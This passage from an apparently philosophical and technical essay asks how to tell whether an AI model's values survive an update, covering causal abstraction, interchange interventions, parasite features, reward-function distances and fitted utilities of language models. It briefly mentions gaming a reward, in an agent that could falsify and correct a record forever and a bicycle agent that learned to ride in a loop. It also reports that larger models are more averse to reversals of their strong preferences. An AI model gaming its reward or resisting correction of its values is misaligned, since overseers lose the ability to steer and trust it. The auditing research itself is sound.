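Most similarity measures respond to differences between networks even when those differences have no effect, and they ignore the weights leading out of the hidden layer. We could instead describe roughly what a network computes and check whether that description still predicts the results of interventions on the network after an update. An idea about causation from the philosophy of mind suggests how rough the description should be.

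In "Mental Causation" (1992), the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at a scarlet triangle, but it would have pecked at a crimson one too, so Yablo thought it more accurate to say that it pecked because the triangle was red than because the triangle was scarlet. He held that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that we should describe it in as much detail as the effect requires and no more. James Woodward, who explains causation in terms of what would happen under interventions, has defended a similar requirement.

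In the original test network, the honest option A would beat the beneficial option B with any v above 0.65. Explaining A's win by its actual v of 1.0 is therefore too specific, in the same way as "scarlet". But we need the exact value to explain why A scored exactly 2.1, so how coarsely to describe v depends on which effect we want to explain. Change 1 moves the threshold from 0.65 to 0.70, so a description that still holds after the update has to be even coarser, such as "the more honest option wins".

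### Simplifying before or after an intervention

The theory of *causal abstraction* makes this idea precise. A *causal model* is a set of variables with a rule for each one that calculates its value, usually from other variables. A neural network is a causal model with very many variables, and a rough description of what it does can be a causal model with only a few. Two maps connect them. The map τ translates a complete state of the network into a state of the coarse model, and the map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the coarse model. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

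τ(Run(network under i)) = Run(coarse model under ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and then simplify the result. On the right, we simplify first and then intervene. If both always give the same result, the coarse model correctly predicts the effects of every permitted intervention at the coarse level. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this definition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), but gave no criterion for choosing among a model's exact transformations.

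Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern found the definition too flexible and developed stricter ones in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). Their strictest, *constructive abstraction*, requires each coarse variable to correspond to its own group of detailed variables. The groups cannot overlap, but some detailed variables may belong to no group.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example based on a task that psychologists have used with children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The coarse model has a variable for each pair, which records whether its objects match, and an output that compares the two variables.

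They also give a ReLU network for the task, with the numbers x₁ to x₄ as inputs. Its first two hidden units are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the first pair matches, and exactly one is positive if it doesn't, so together they correspond to the coarse variable for the first pair. When both pairs match, the output is "yes". If we then set the first hidden unit to 1, the output becomes "no". The coarse model gives the same result when we change its first variable from "match" to "no match".

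### Copying a state from one run into another

Setting a unit to an arbitrary number can put it in a state that no input would produce. An *interchange intervention* instead copies a state that the network produced for one input and pastes it into a run on another input. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the network's output matches the coarse model's prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) brings many other methods into the same framework, including activation steering, the kind of intervention that changed the questionnaire answers in Han and colleagues' experiment.

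This suggests a criterion for values: a value persists through an update if the same coarse model still predicts the effects of interventions on it. We can try this on the test network with the coarse rule "honesty decides; benefit breaks ties", letting v stand for an option's honesty and u for its benefit. With no swap, the rule predicts that A wins. If we give A the v that B produced, the two options tie on honesty, so B should win on benefit. If we give B the v that A produced, they tie again, and B should win again. Each cell gives A's score and then B's:

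| | No swap (A should win) | A given B's v (B should win) | B given A's v (B should win) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1, 1.4 | 0.5, 1.4 | 2.1, 3.0 | 3 |
| Change 1 | 2.1, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | 2.1, 3.1 | 3 |
| Change 2 | 2.1, 2.2 | 0.5, 2.2 | 2.1, 3.8 | 2 |
| Change 3 | 2.1, 1.4 | 0.5, 1.4 | 2.1, 3.0 | 3 |
| Change 4 | 0.5, 3.0 | 2.1, 3.0 | 0.5, 1.4 | 2 |

Change 3 distorted the distances between activations, but it makes no difference here because the copied state and the state it replaces come from the same network and are both on the doubled scale.

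The tests fail to separate Change 2 from Change 4 because both swaps give the two options the same v. This cancels v out, so u alone determines the choice. Since u responds mainly to benefit in every row, B always wins. These two tests would give the same results even if v counted against honesty.

The two changes differ in how a swap affects A's own score. Replacing A's v with B's lowers A's score from 2.1 to 0.5 after Change 2, just as in the original network, but raises it from 0.5 to 2.1 after Change 4. So under the coarse rule "the more honest an option is, the higher it scores", the honesty value stays the same after Change 2 but not after Change 4. The same comparison detects a change in v's outgoing weight from 2 to −2, which did not show up in the cluster trees or the distances between activations. After that change, the swap raises A's score from −1.9 to −0.3.

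Whether the value survives Change 2 therefore depends on which coarse variables we test. If the coarse model's only outcome is which of the two options wins, the value is lost, but if the outcome is each option's score, it survives. The proportionality requirement can't settle this, because we have to choose the effect before we can ask how much detail it requires.

The choice of interventions matters too. Suppose we give A's v to an option with no honesty and no benefit, and compare it with an option that has h = 0 and b = 0.5. The rule "honesty decides" predicts that the first option wins. It wins after Change 2, by 2.0 to 1.1, but loses after Change 4, by 0.4 to 1.5. So a better choice of swaps would have let us distinguish the two changes by looking only at winners. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) points out more generally that permitting fewer interventions weakens the connection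 between the detailed and coarse models. It includes an example in which a coarse model still counts as an exact transformation after losing one of its causal links.

Change 5 leaves every number in the table unchanged, so the rule still passes all three tests. The rule fails only for convincing lies, and only if "honesty" in the rule means an option's real honesty.

### When the rule is only nearly true

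Strictly speaking, "honesty decides" is false even of the original network. An option with h = 0.6 and no benefit scores 1.26 and loses to B, although it is more honest. If we draw pairs of options at random, with h and b each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the more honest option wins this often:

| | More honest option wins |
|---|---|
| Original | 81% |
| Change 1 | 80% |
| Change 2 | 74% |
| Change 3 | 81% |
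| Change 4 | 55% |

A coarse model that makes some errors can still be an *approximate* abstraction, as Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern proposed in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019). *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that this is the realistic aim for large language models. A percentage like those in the table also measures how near a near-realization is, which Lewis's account did not do. But it doesn't settle how near is near enough, since Change 2 would fail with a threshold of 75% and pass with one of 70%.

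The more accurate description of a model's values isn't always the better one. Suppose an update makes a language model lie about one company's products but leaves it honest about everything else. The coarse description "it favors honest answers" now makes some wrong predictions, while "it favors honest answers except about that company" makes none. But if we always preferred the more accurate description, we could never say that a model has a value and sometimes fails to act on it.

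Geiger and colleagues discuss the same problem for representations. A network can misrepresent something only if we describe the network with a coarse model that doesn't fit it perfectly. Among their reasons for preferring the less accurate model are that the larger system may treat the exception as an error and tend to correct it, and that simpler descriptions may generally predict better. We could test the model that lies about one company by pointing out its lies. If it withdraws them, it is reasonable to say that it still values honesty and that the update caused a lapse. If it keeps defending them, the exception looks more like part of what it values.

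### Many explanations of one small network

If several coarse models fit a network equally well, an update might preserve one and destroy another. To count how many models fit, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search through the possible explanations.

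They searched in two ways. First, they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. Second, they started with two of the 56 algorithms they had enumerated for building XOR from simple gates, and looked for groups of units that behaved like the gates under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

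Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, a search found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

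These are toy networks, and large models may behave differently. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied real models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. This is mildly encouraging for values that a model acts on consistently, but less so for close choices between honesty and benefit, which an update is most likely to reverse.

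Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may not matter if explanations aren't unique, as long as each one lets us predict and control the network. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But explanations that fit a network equally well today can give different answers about whether an update has changed it. Before Change 2, "honesty decides" and "more honesty means a higher score" both passed every test we gave them. Afterward, only the second did.

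We can't avoid the choice by requiring every description that fits the network to still fit after an update. The network's complete causal model fits it perfectly, and almost every update changes that model. The requirement would therefore bring back the total role and the holism that coarse models were meant to avoid.

### Maps that find an algorithm anywhere

So far, v has stood for honesty all by itself. Trained networks rarely give a coarse variable its own units, and then grouping units isn't enough. We have already met a spread-out version of the test network, in which

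p = ReLU(0.8h + 0.4b)

q = ReLU(0.7h + 0.6b)

score = 1.4p + 1.4q

If we copy B's p into A, A still wins by 1.54 to 1.4, and if we copy B's q instead, A wins by 1.96 to 1.4. So neither unit behaves like the honesty variable in the rule. But 3p − 2q always equals h, and 4q − 3.5p always equals b. If we copy B's value of 3p − 2q into A and leave 4q − 3.5p unchanged, A's score falls to 0 and B wins, as the rule predicts.

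Researchers usually search for such combinations with *distributed alignment search*, which trains a map from the units to new variables so that swapping the new variables has the effects the coarse model predicts. The standard version only allows the map to rotate the activation space. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough to find the matching-pairs algorithm in a trained network where no grouping of the units had worked.

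But some information in networks may not lie along straight directions, which is a reason to allow curved maps as well. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed what happens if we allow any reversible map at all. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

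- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and arranged in such a way, that the algorithm's variables fit into it.

Intuitively, if every input produces a different hidden state, a complicated enough map can identify the input from that state. It can then pick a hidden state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map is then doing the algorithm's computation, and the network contributes little more than the ability to produce each output.

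Their experiments went further than the theorem, because some of the networks couldn't do the task. On the matching-pairs task, a curved map reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy in networks with random weights. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. A curved map reached 100% on this task, even in models with random weights. Maps limited to rotations came close to 100% only in a fully trained model.

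Interventions were supposed to exclude cases like Block's bucket, which counts only if we pair its states with numbers after the fact. They can't exclude such cases if any map is allowed. An honesty value would then survive any update that left the network's choices fitting the rule when no one intervenes, because some map would always make the results of the swaps fit the rule too.

### Prediction as a check on the map

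Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this result and keep the permissive definition. Even a bizarre map gives us control over the network, because it tells us which interventions will have which effects. But they deny that every such map explains the network's behavior. A good explanation also helps us predict what the network will do with inputs we haven't tried. If a child solves the matching-pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing the two relations, she should also be able to solve it with arrows. We can expect the same of a network only if the variables we found are ones it uses on new inputs.

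Some evidence supports this reply. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how models would perform on variants of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira. The reply also suits values well, since a value is supposed to affect choices across many situations, and an "honesty variable" that works only for the prompts researchers used to find it doesn't do that.

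Requiring the map to be linear doesn't completely remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that controls the output. We can see this in the test network by setting v's outgoing weight to zero, so that v still detects honesty but the score is just u. Suppose we then describe the hidden layer by the variables v and w = u − 2v. If we copy A's v into B and hold w fixed, u has to rise by 1.6, which raises B's score from 1.0 to 2.6. The same swap raised B's score by 1.6 in the original network, so v appears to affect the score as much as before, although it now has no effect. Switching v off while holding u fixed reveals this, because the score doesn't change.

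Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such *parasite features* in language models. In one experiment, they invented a false rule of English, in which "man" takes a singular verb and "woman" takes a plural one. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a direction along which swapping the subject's gender changed the number of the verb. In another, they looked for the "carry the one" step when Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. Swaps along the direction they found changed the tens digit as if the model were carrying. But removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely needed them to add. They caution that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this result is strong evidence rather than proof.

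An auditor who looks for an honesty value should therefore also remove the state and check whether the model's ordinary choices change. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind such causal claims. One assumption it lists for causal abstraction, that the network and the coarse model still correspond under intervention, fails here.

Another response is to compare two networks without naming an algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter to the task. If one network's variants resemble the other network at least as closely as they resemble the original, the two networks probably work the same way. Sun and Toneva tested this on 600 models that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They had built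 the models around six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agreement was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

A developer could use this to detect that an update had changed how a model makes its choices, even if nobody had written down a rule for those choices. But the developer has to know which parts matter to the task. The resemblance measure also ignores linear transformations of the activations, so, like CCA, it can't distinguish Change 3 from Change 4.

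### Keeping the map or fitting it again

Even if we allow only linear maps, check them on new inputs and remove the states they identify, we still have to decide whether to keep the same map after an update or fit a new one. Keeping the map gives the wrong answer if v and u exchange all their weights. The network computes exactly what it did before, but the map now points to the unit that responds to benefit. Replacing that unit's value on A with its value on B raises A's score from 2.1 to 3.0.

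Fitting a new map solves this problem but creates another. After Change 4, v = 0.2h + 1.0b and u = 0.1h + 1.0b, so 10(v − u) equals h, and a new linear map could treat 10(v − u) as the honesty variable. If we copy B's value for this variable into A and hold benefit fixed, A's score falls from 0.5 to 0. By the rule "more honesty means a higher score", the honesty value has stayed the same through Change 4, even though a criterion was supposed to catch that change.

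The network still gives honesty a little credit after Change 4, so this isn't a parasite feature, though a unit of benefit now counts six times as much as a unit of honesty. The honesty value had become very weak, but keeping v as the honesty variable made it look as if the value had gone. To say that the value is lost, we need to require a minimum effect, which is the same decision about priority that came up when we looked for the core role of a value.

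Restricting the map therefore brings back part of the problem of choosing a core role. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. We can still test a particular map, because a bad one should fail on new inputs or involve states that the network doesn't need. The coarse model is harder to test this way. "Honesty decides" and "more honesty means a higher score" both usefully describe the original network, and we can't tell from further swaps which one a developer meant by "the honesty value".

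## Same preferences: comparing reward and utility functions

"Honesty decides" and "more honesty means a higher score" both describe how a network arrives at its choices. Under a coarser criterion, a network's values stay the same after an update if the network still ranks the possible outcomes in the same way, however it arrives at that ranking.

Economists describe such a ranking with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, higher for preferred outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* gives a number to each step an agent takes, and training aims for behavior that collects as much reward as possible over time. A trained network's preferences can differ from what its training rewarded, but if we have a function that describes those preferences, we can compare it with another using the same methods we use for reward functions. The main complication is that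 very different functions can lead to identical behavior.

### Changing the rewards but not the behavior

Suppose a program keeps a record that is either true or false, and at each step it can change the record or leave it alone. It gets a reward of 1 for every step in which a true record stays true, and 0 otherwise. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ, here 0.9, so later rewards count for less. The best *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, is to correct a false record immediately and then leave it alone.

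Doubling all the rewards wouldn't change the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a less obvious change is also harmless. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add this to the reward for every step from s to the next state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. In the example, let the potential be 10 when the record is true and 0 when it is false:

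| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A false record stays false | 0 | 0 |
| A false record becomes true | 0 | 9 |
| A true record becomes false | 0 | −10 |
| A true record stays true | 1 | 0 |

The two reward functions favor the same behavior, though they seem to express different values. The original rewards keeping the record true, while the shaped one rewards corrections and penalizes falsification. If the record starts out false, correcting it and then leaving it alone earns a total of 9 under either function. If it starts out true, shaping lowers every policy's total by 10, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In general, the potential the agent gains on entering a state cancels when it leaves, so only the potential of the starting state remains.

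Without the penalty for falsification, an agent rewarded 9 for each correction would do best by falsifying and correcting the record forever. Similarly, when designers rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for progress toward a goal, it learned to ride in a loop. Ng and colleagues also proved that shaping and positive scaling are the only changes to the reward that are safe in general, because any other change can make the agent behave worse in some environment.

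### From harmless differences to a distance

To compare two reward functions, we can first remove these harmless differences and then measure what remains. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, did this with a distance they called EPIC. It first puts each function R into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

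Here a is the action taken, and E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. When the potential of s rises, the reward for every step out of s and the average that the formula subtracts fall by the same amount, so the changes cancel. If we draw both states of the record equally often, the original and shaped rewards become the same four numbers, in the order of the table: −0.225, 0.225, −0.725 and 0.725.

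EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen range of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent functions to 1 for opposite ones and doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

A small EPIC distance D between two reward functions limits the *regret*, the reward we lose by following the best policy for one function when we care about the other. The regret is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the rewards and K is large if the policies often take steps that the comparison rarely included. This limit holds even in environments where nobody has tested the agent. With γ = 0.9, however, this limit is at least 160‖R‖D, so D must be very small to rule out a serious loss. A large distance doesn't always mean a large regret, because if every action led to a random state, all policies would do equally well whatever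 the rewards.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) compares reward functions within one known environment, which lets it bound worst-case regret from both above and below. Fixing the environment also makes another difference between reward functions harmless. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 2 in one state and 0 in the other is equivalent to a reward of 1 in both. STARC distances ignore this difference, as well as shaping and scale, and are zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues measure regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They argue that comparing regret with ‖R‖, as EPIC does, can hide a serious loss, because the rewards can be large even when little depends on the choice of policy.

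In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimates in larger environments are less reliable. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped version of it was about 0.9, although the true distance is 0. The estimated distance to the opposite reward function was about 1.7, so the order was still correct. But an auditor couldn't infer from an estimate of 0.9 alone that a system's preferences had changed.

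Comparing functions within one environment can miss differences that matter when that environment changes. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state X to Y and Y to Z, but an agent has learned to prefer X to Z and Z to Y. The agent goes to X, as the user wants. If X later becomes unreachable, it goes to Z, the user's last choice. A STARC distance would reflect the disagreement if the agent could reach Y and Z in the original environment, but not if both were unreachable there.

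EPIC includes steps that are impossible in the original environment, so it can detect the disagreement in either case. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned reward functions can be inaccurate on steps unlike those in their training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses comparisons where few of the possible steps are available, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure based directly on preference orderings.

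### How many options to compare

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's *value system* as a ranking of options, with ties allowed. Two functions are equivalent over a set of options if they rank those options the same way.

Their example is a choice between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. An agent that weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability scores the city route −5.6 and the highway −5.4, so it takes the highway. An agent that cared only about sustainability would also take the highway, so by this definition the two agents have the same value system over these routes. We would need more routes to discover that only one agent cares about efficiency.

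The test network has the same problem. When h and b are not negative, its score is a simple sum. We can rank four options: A (honest), B (beneficial), C (both) and N (neither). The last two columns of the table instead use options spread evenly over all values of h and b between 0 and 1. For a single choice, EPIC's first stage subtracts the average score. The regret is the most we could lose, by the original score, if the changed network chose between two options for us. We express it as a percentage of 3.5, the gap between C and N.

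| | Score | Ranking | EPIC distance from the original | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1h + 1.4b | C, A, B, N | 0 | 0% |
| Change 1 | 2.1h + 1.5b | C, A, B, N | 0.02 | 3% |
| Change 2 | 2.1h + 2.2b | C, B, A, N | 0.11 | 22% |
| Change 3 | 2.1h + 1.4b | C, A, B, N | 0 | 0% |
| Change 4 | 0.5h + 3.0b | C, B, A, N | 0.40 | 53% |

The four options rank in the same order after Changes 2 and 4, but the exchange rates distinguish an honesty value that benefit has outweighed from one that benefit has replaced. One unit of honesty offsets 0.95 units of benefit after Change 2 but only 0.17 after Change 4.

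We can recover this difference from choices by adding options in between. An option with h = 0 and b = 0.5 loses to A after Change 2 (1.1 to 2.1) but beats A after Change 4 (1.5 to 0.5). A lottery with equal chances of B and N reveals the same difference without any new options, if the network ranks lotteries by their average score. Skalse and colleagues note that two utility functions agree about every lottery only if multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. A full enough set of preferences therefore determines the exchange rate.

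But requiring every preference to stay the same is too strict, because even Change 1 reverses some close choices. The distances are more useful. Change 3 doesn't affect them, they are much larger for Change 4 than for Change 2, and we can compute them without matching hidden units or searching for a map. We still have to choose a threshold, and a value's priority can matter in its own right, so a distance of 0.11 may or may not be too large. Like the exchange rate, the distances also can't show whether honesty now counts for less or benefit counts for more.

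After Change 5, the ranking is the same if we describe options by the numbers h and b. But it has changed if we describe them by what is true of them, because a convincing lie with no benefit used to tie with N and now ties with A.

### Utilities fitted to a language model's choices

We can fit a utility function to a language model's choices, even though nobody can read a formula like 2.1h + 1.4b off the model itself. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this with 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B".

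The answers sometimes varied, so Mazeika and colleagues treated each outcome's utility as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring outcome x to outcome y is then

P = F((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where F is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. They chose the means and variances that best fitted the answers.

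The fit was better for larger models. One check was to look for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. No ranking can contain a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce one in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. As models became more capable, a lottery's utility also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, so lotteries could help compare real models too.

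Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Their results are good evidence that the models answer this kind of question consistently, but weaker evidence that they have values, meaning lasting states that affect choices across many situations. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is far from random, but the models often chose differently when the format changed.

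Wording also affected one of the best-known results. To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form a ln(N) + b, where a and b are constants, to the utility of N units of each good. They found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. But they note that the same model, asked outright, may deny valuing one country's people more than another's.

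They take the forced choices to reveal values that the direct answer hides. That may be right, but the forced choice didn't allow the answer that the lives are equally valuable. The exchange rate also depends on the curve, which here gives as much added utility for going from one life saved to two as for going from 1,000 to 2,000. Where such curves are shallow, a small gap in utility corresponds to a large ratio of lives.

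The order of the options can also affect the answer, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and combined the results. This prevents a preference for the first option from looking like a preference for an outcome, but it also hides the size of the order effect. If one model picks x every time when x comes first and 60% of the time when x comes second, and another picks x 80% of the time in either position, both get a combined figure of 80%. A model that always answered "A" would get 50% and look indifferent. A developer who compares a model before and after an update should therefore also compare the results for each order separately. Otherwise, an update that changed only the model's sensitivity to position could look like a change in the strength of its preferences.

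Random variation in the answers also matters because it makes scaling affect choices. EPIC and STARC ignore positive scaling because it doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change how often a model with variable answers chooses the best option. If we add random noise with a variance of 1 to each score in the test network, A beats B 69% of the time. Doubling both outgoing weights keeps the scores in the same order but raises that to 84%. Anyone relying on the network to choose A would notice the difference, even though the EPIC and STARC distances between the original and scaled networks are both zero.

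Mazeika and colleagues also measured something like the commitment that Lewis and Sripada require. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and fitted utilities to those futures too. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. As Mazeika and colleagues point out, this shows the models' stated preferences but doesn't show that they would resist retraining.

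### Same choices for different reasons

A functionalist can object that two systems may share their preferences for different internal reasons and then part ways in a situation that nobody tested. We have already met an update to the test network that leaves every score unchanged, which raises the b-to-v weight from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers the b-to-u weight from 1.0 to 0.8. But suppose some options are harmful, so that b can be negative. One option is fully honest but very harmful (h = 1, b = −4), and another is barely honest but harmless (h = 0.1, b = 0):

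| | Honest but harmful | Barely honest, harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| After the update | 0 | 0.21 |

The original network chooses the harmful option, and the updated one doesn't. The harm now switches v off completely because v responds more strongly to b. A developer who tested only harmless options could have compared millions of choices without finding any difference.

Someone who cares only about choices can reply that this example supports their view. The internal difference matters here because it leads to a different choice, so the developer should have tested more options. If two networks would choose alike in every possible situation, a customer would seem to lose nothing by getting one instead of the other.

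Lewis's theory gives some support to the idea that preferences describe a functional role. As Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation*, Lewis often took a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as the basic unit. We can label such a system with probabilities and utilities, much as we label temperatures with numbers. The number we give a temperature depends on our choice of unit and zero point, and nothing in a hot object has to represent it. Similarly, a fitted utility function could describe the role of a network's whole set of values without corresponding to any particular part of the network.

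But besides choices, Lewis's roles include how beliefs change in response to evidence and how beliefs and desires together produce intentions. A system that favored honest options only because it believed honesty would bring some other benefit could make the same choices as one that valued honesty for its own sake. Their choices would differ once they learned that the benefit was gone. Someone who compares values by choices alone can add this situation to the ones tested, but the list then grows quickly.

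Even if we care only about a network's choices, we have a reason to look inside it, because no developer can test every situation and the internal route is often the best evidence about the untested ones. In the example with harmful options, v switches off when b falls below −5h in the original network and below about −3.3h after the update. Someone who learned this from the weights could predict the disagreement without testing either network on a harmful option.

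It is also unclear which situations count as possible. If we intervene to reduce v to 53% of its normal strength, the original network chooses B over A, while the updated one still chooses A. Further training can also cause two networks that currently make all the same choices to choose differently. If "every possible situation" includes interventions and further training, the full set of preferences becomes almost as sensitive to updates as the total role. If it doesn't, someone has to decide which situations to leave out, and a customer who plans to fine-tune the model would leave out different ones from a customer who will use it as it is.

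## What fine-tuning does to value-related states in language models

A customer who plans to fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) needs to know what will happen to its existing values. The holism argument implies that almost every update changes all of them, but it doesn't imply how much. Experiments on language models give a better idea of the size of the changes, although most of them didn't study values.

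Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate sample answers. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning or *preference optimization*, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better.

### Few changed weights, many changed roles

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Across seven training methods, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The researchers also repeated two of the training runs with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. This produced almost the same models as the first runs, with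 94% of the weights identical in one case and 90.5% in the other. If most weights stay the same during reinforcement learning, most functional roles may too.

Later work showed that the count of unchanged weights depends on how we measure it. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, but small bf16 numbers can be closer together than that, so this tolerance can miss changes to small weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was exactly the same, and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, which makes each update larger, most of this sparsity disappeared.

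Single updates show the effect of rounding more clearly. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked a model with 30 billion weights through five kinds of reinforcement learning. At each step, more than 99.4% of the weights in the more precise copy changed, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bf16 weights did. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found much the same in five smaller models. They call a change *compute-visible* if it alters a number that the network uses the next time it runs, and about 99% of the weights have no such change in a single update.

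Even the visible changes reach most of the network. If 0.6% of the weights changed at random, a unit with 2,000 incoming weights would have about a 6 in a million chance of keeping them all unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that real changes fall in bands along certain rows and columns of the weight matrices, so more units may keep all their weights than this estimate suggests. But in a mixture-of-experts model, Hu and colleagues found at least one changed weight in about 94% of the weight tensors at each step, and 98% of the experts' tensors changed in every one of ten consecutive steps. Updates in this kind of training therefore probably rarely leave idle experts untouched.

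The changes can also shift a layer's output in many independent directions. The number of these directions is the *rank* of the matrix of changes. A rank-1 change can only shift the output along one line, by an amount that depends on a single feature of the layer's input. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the total change to a typical matrix had a rank more than 99% of the maximum, so it could shift the output in very different directions for different inputs. As in Change 1, a state's role can also change even if none of its own weights do.

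Two training runs that start from the same model tend to change many of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found an overlap of about 60% between runs that differed only in their random seed, compared with 37% expected by chance. However, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the weights of different models trained by reinforcement learning don't move in shared directions. So a developer may be able to predict which weights training will change, but not what the changes will do.

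### When functions share weights

An update may change every role a little or some of them a lot, depending partly on how much the network's functions share weights. In *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, Chindemi and Grewe (2026) use the term *weight entanglement* for when functions depend on overlapping sets of weights, so that nobody can isolate one function and modify it alone. They compare it to an electric motor in which every part contributes to every job. Replacing a worn bearing in such a motor would require retuning the rest.

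Chindemi and Grewe also describe the opposite case, in which removing a certain set of weights should impair one function and leave unrelated ones largely intact, and the same weights should perform that function in different contexts. An honesty value that met this standard would be close to the discrete states that Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought common sense requires. Chindemi and Grewe mainly propose a new kind of network that would meet the standard, and don't claim that present language models do.

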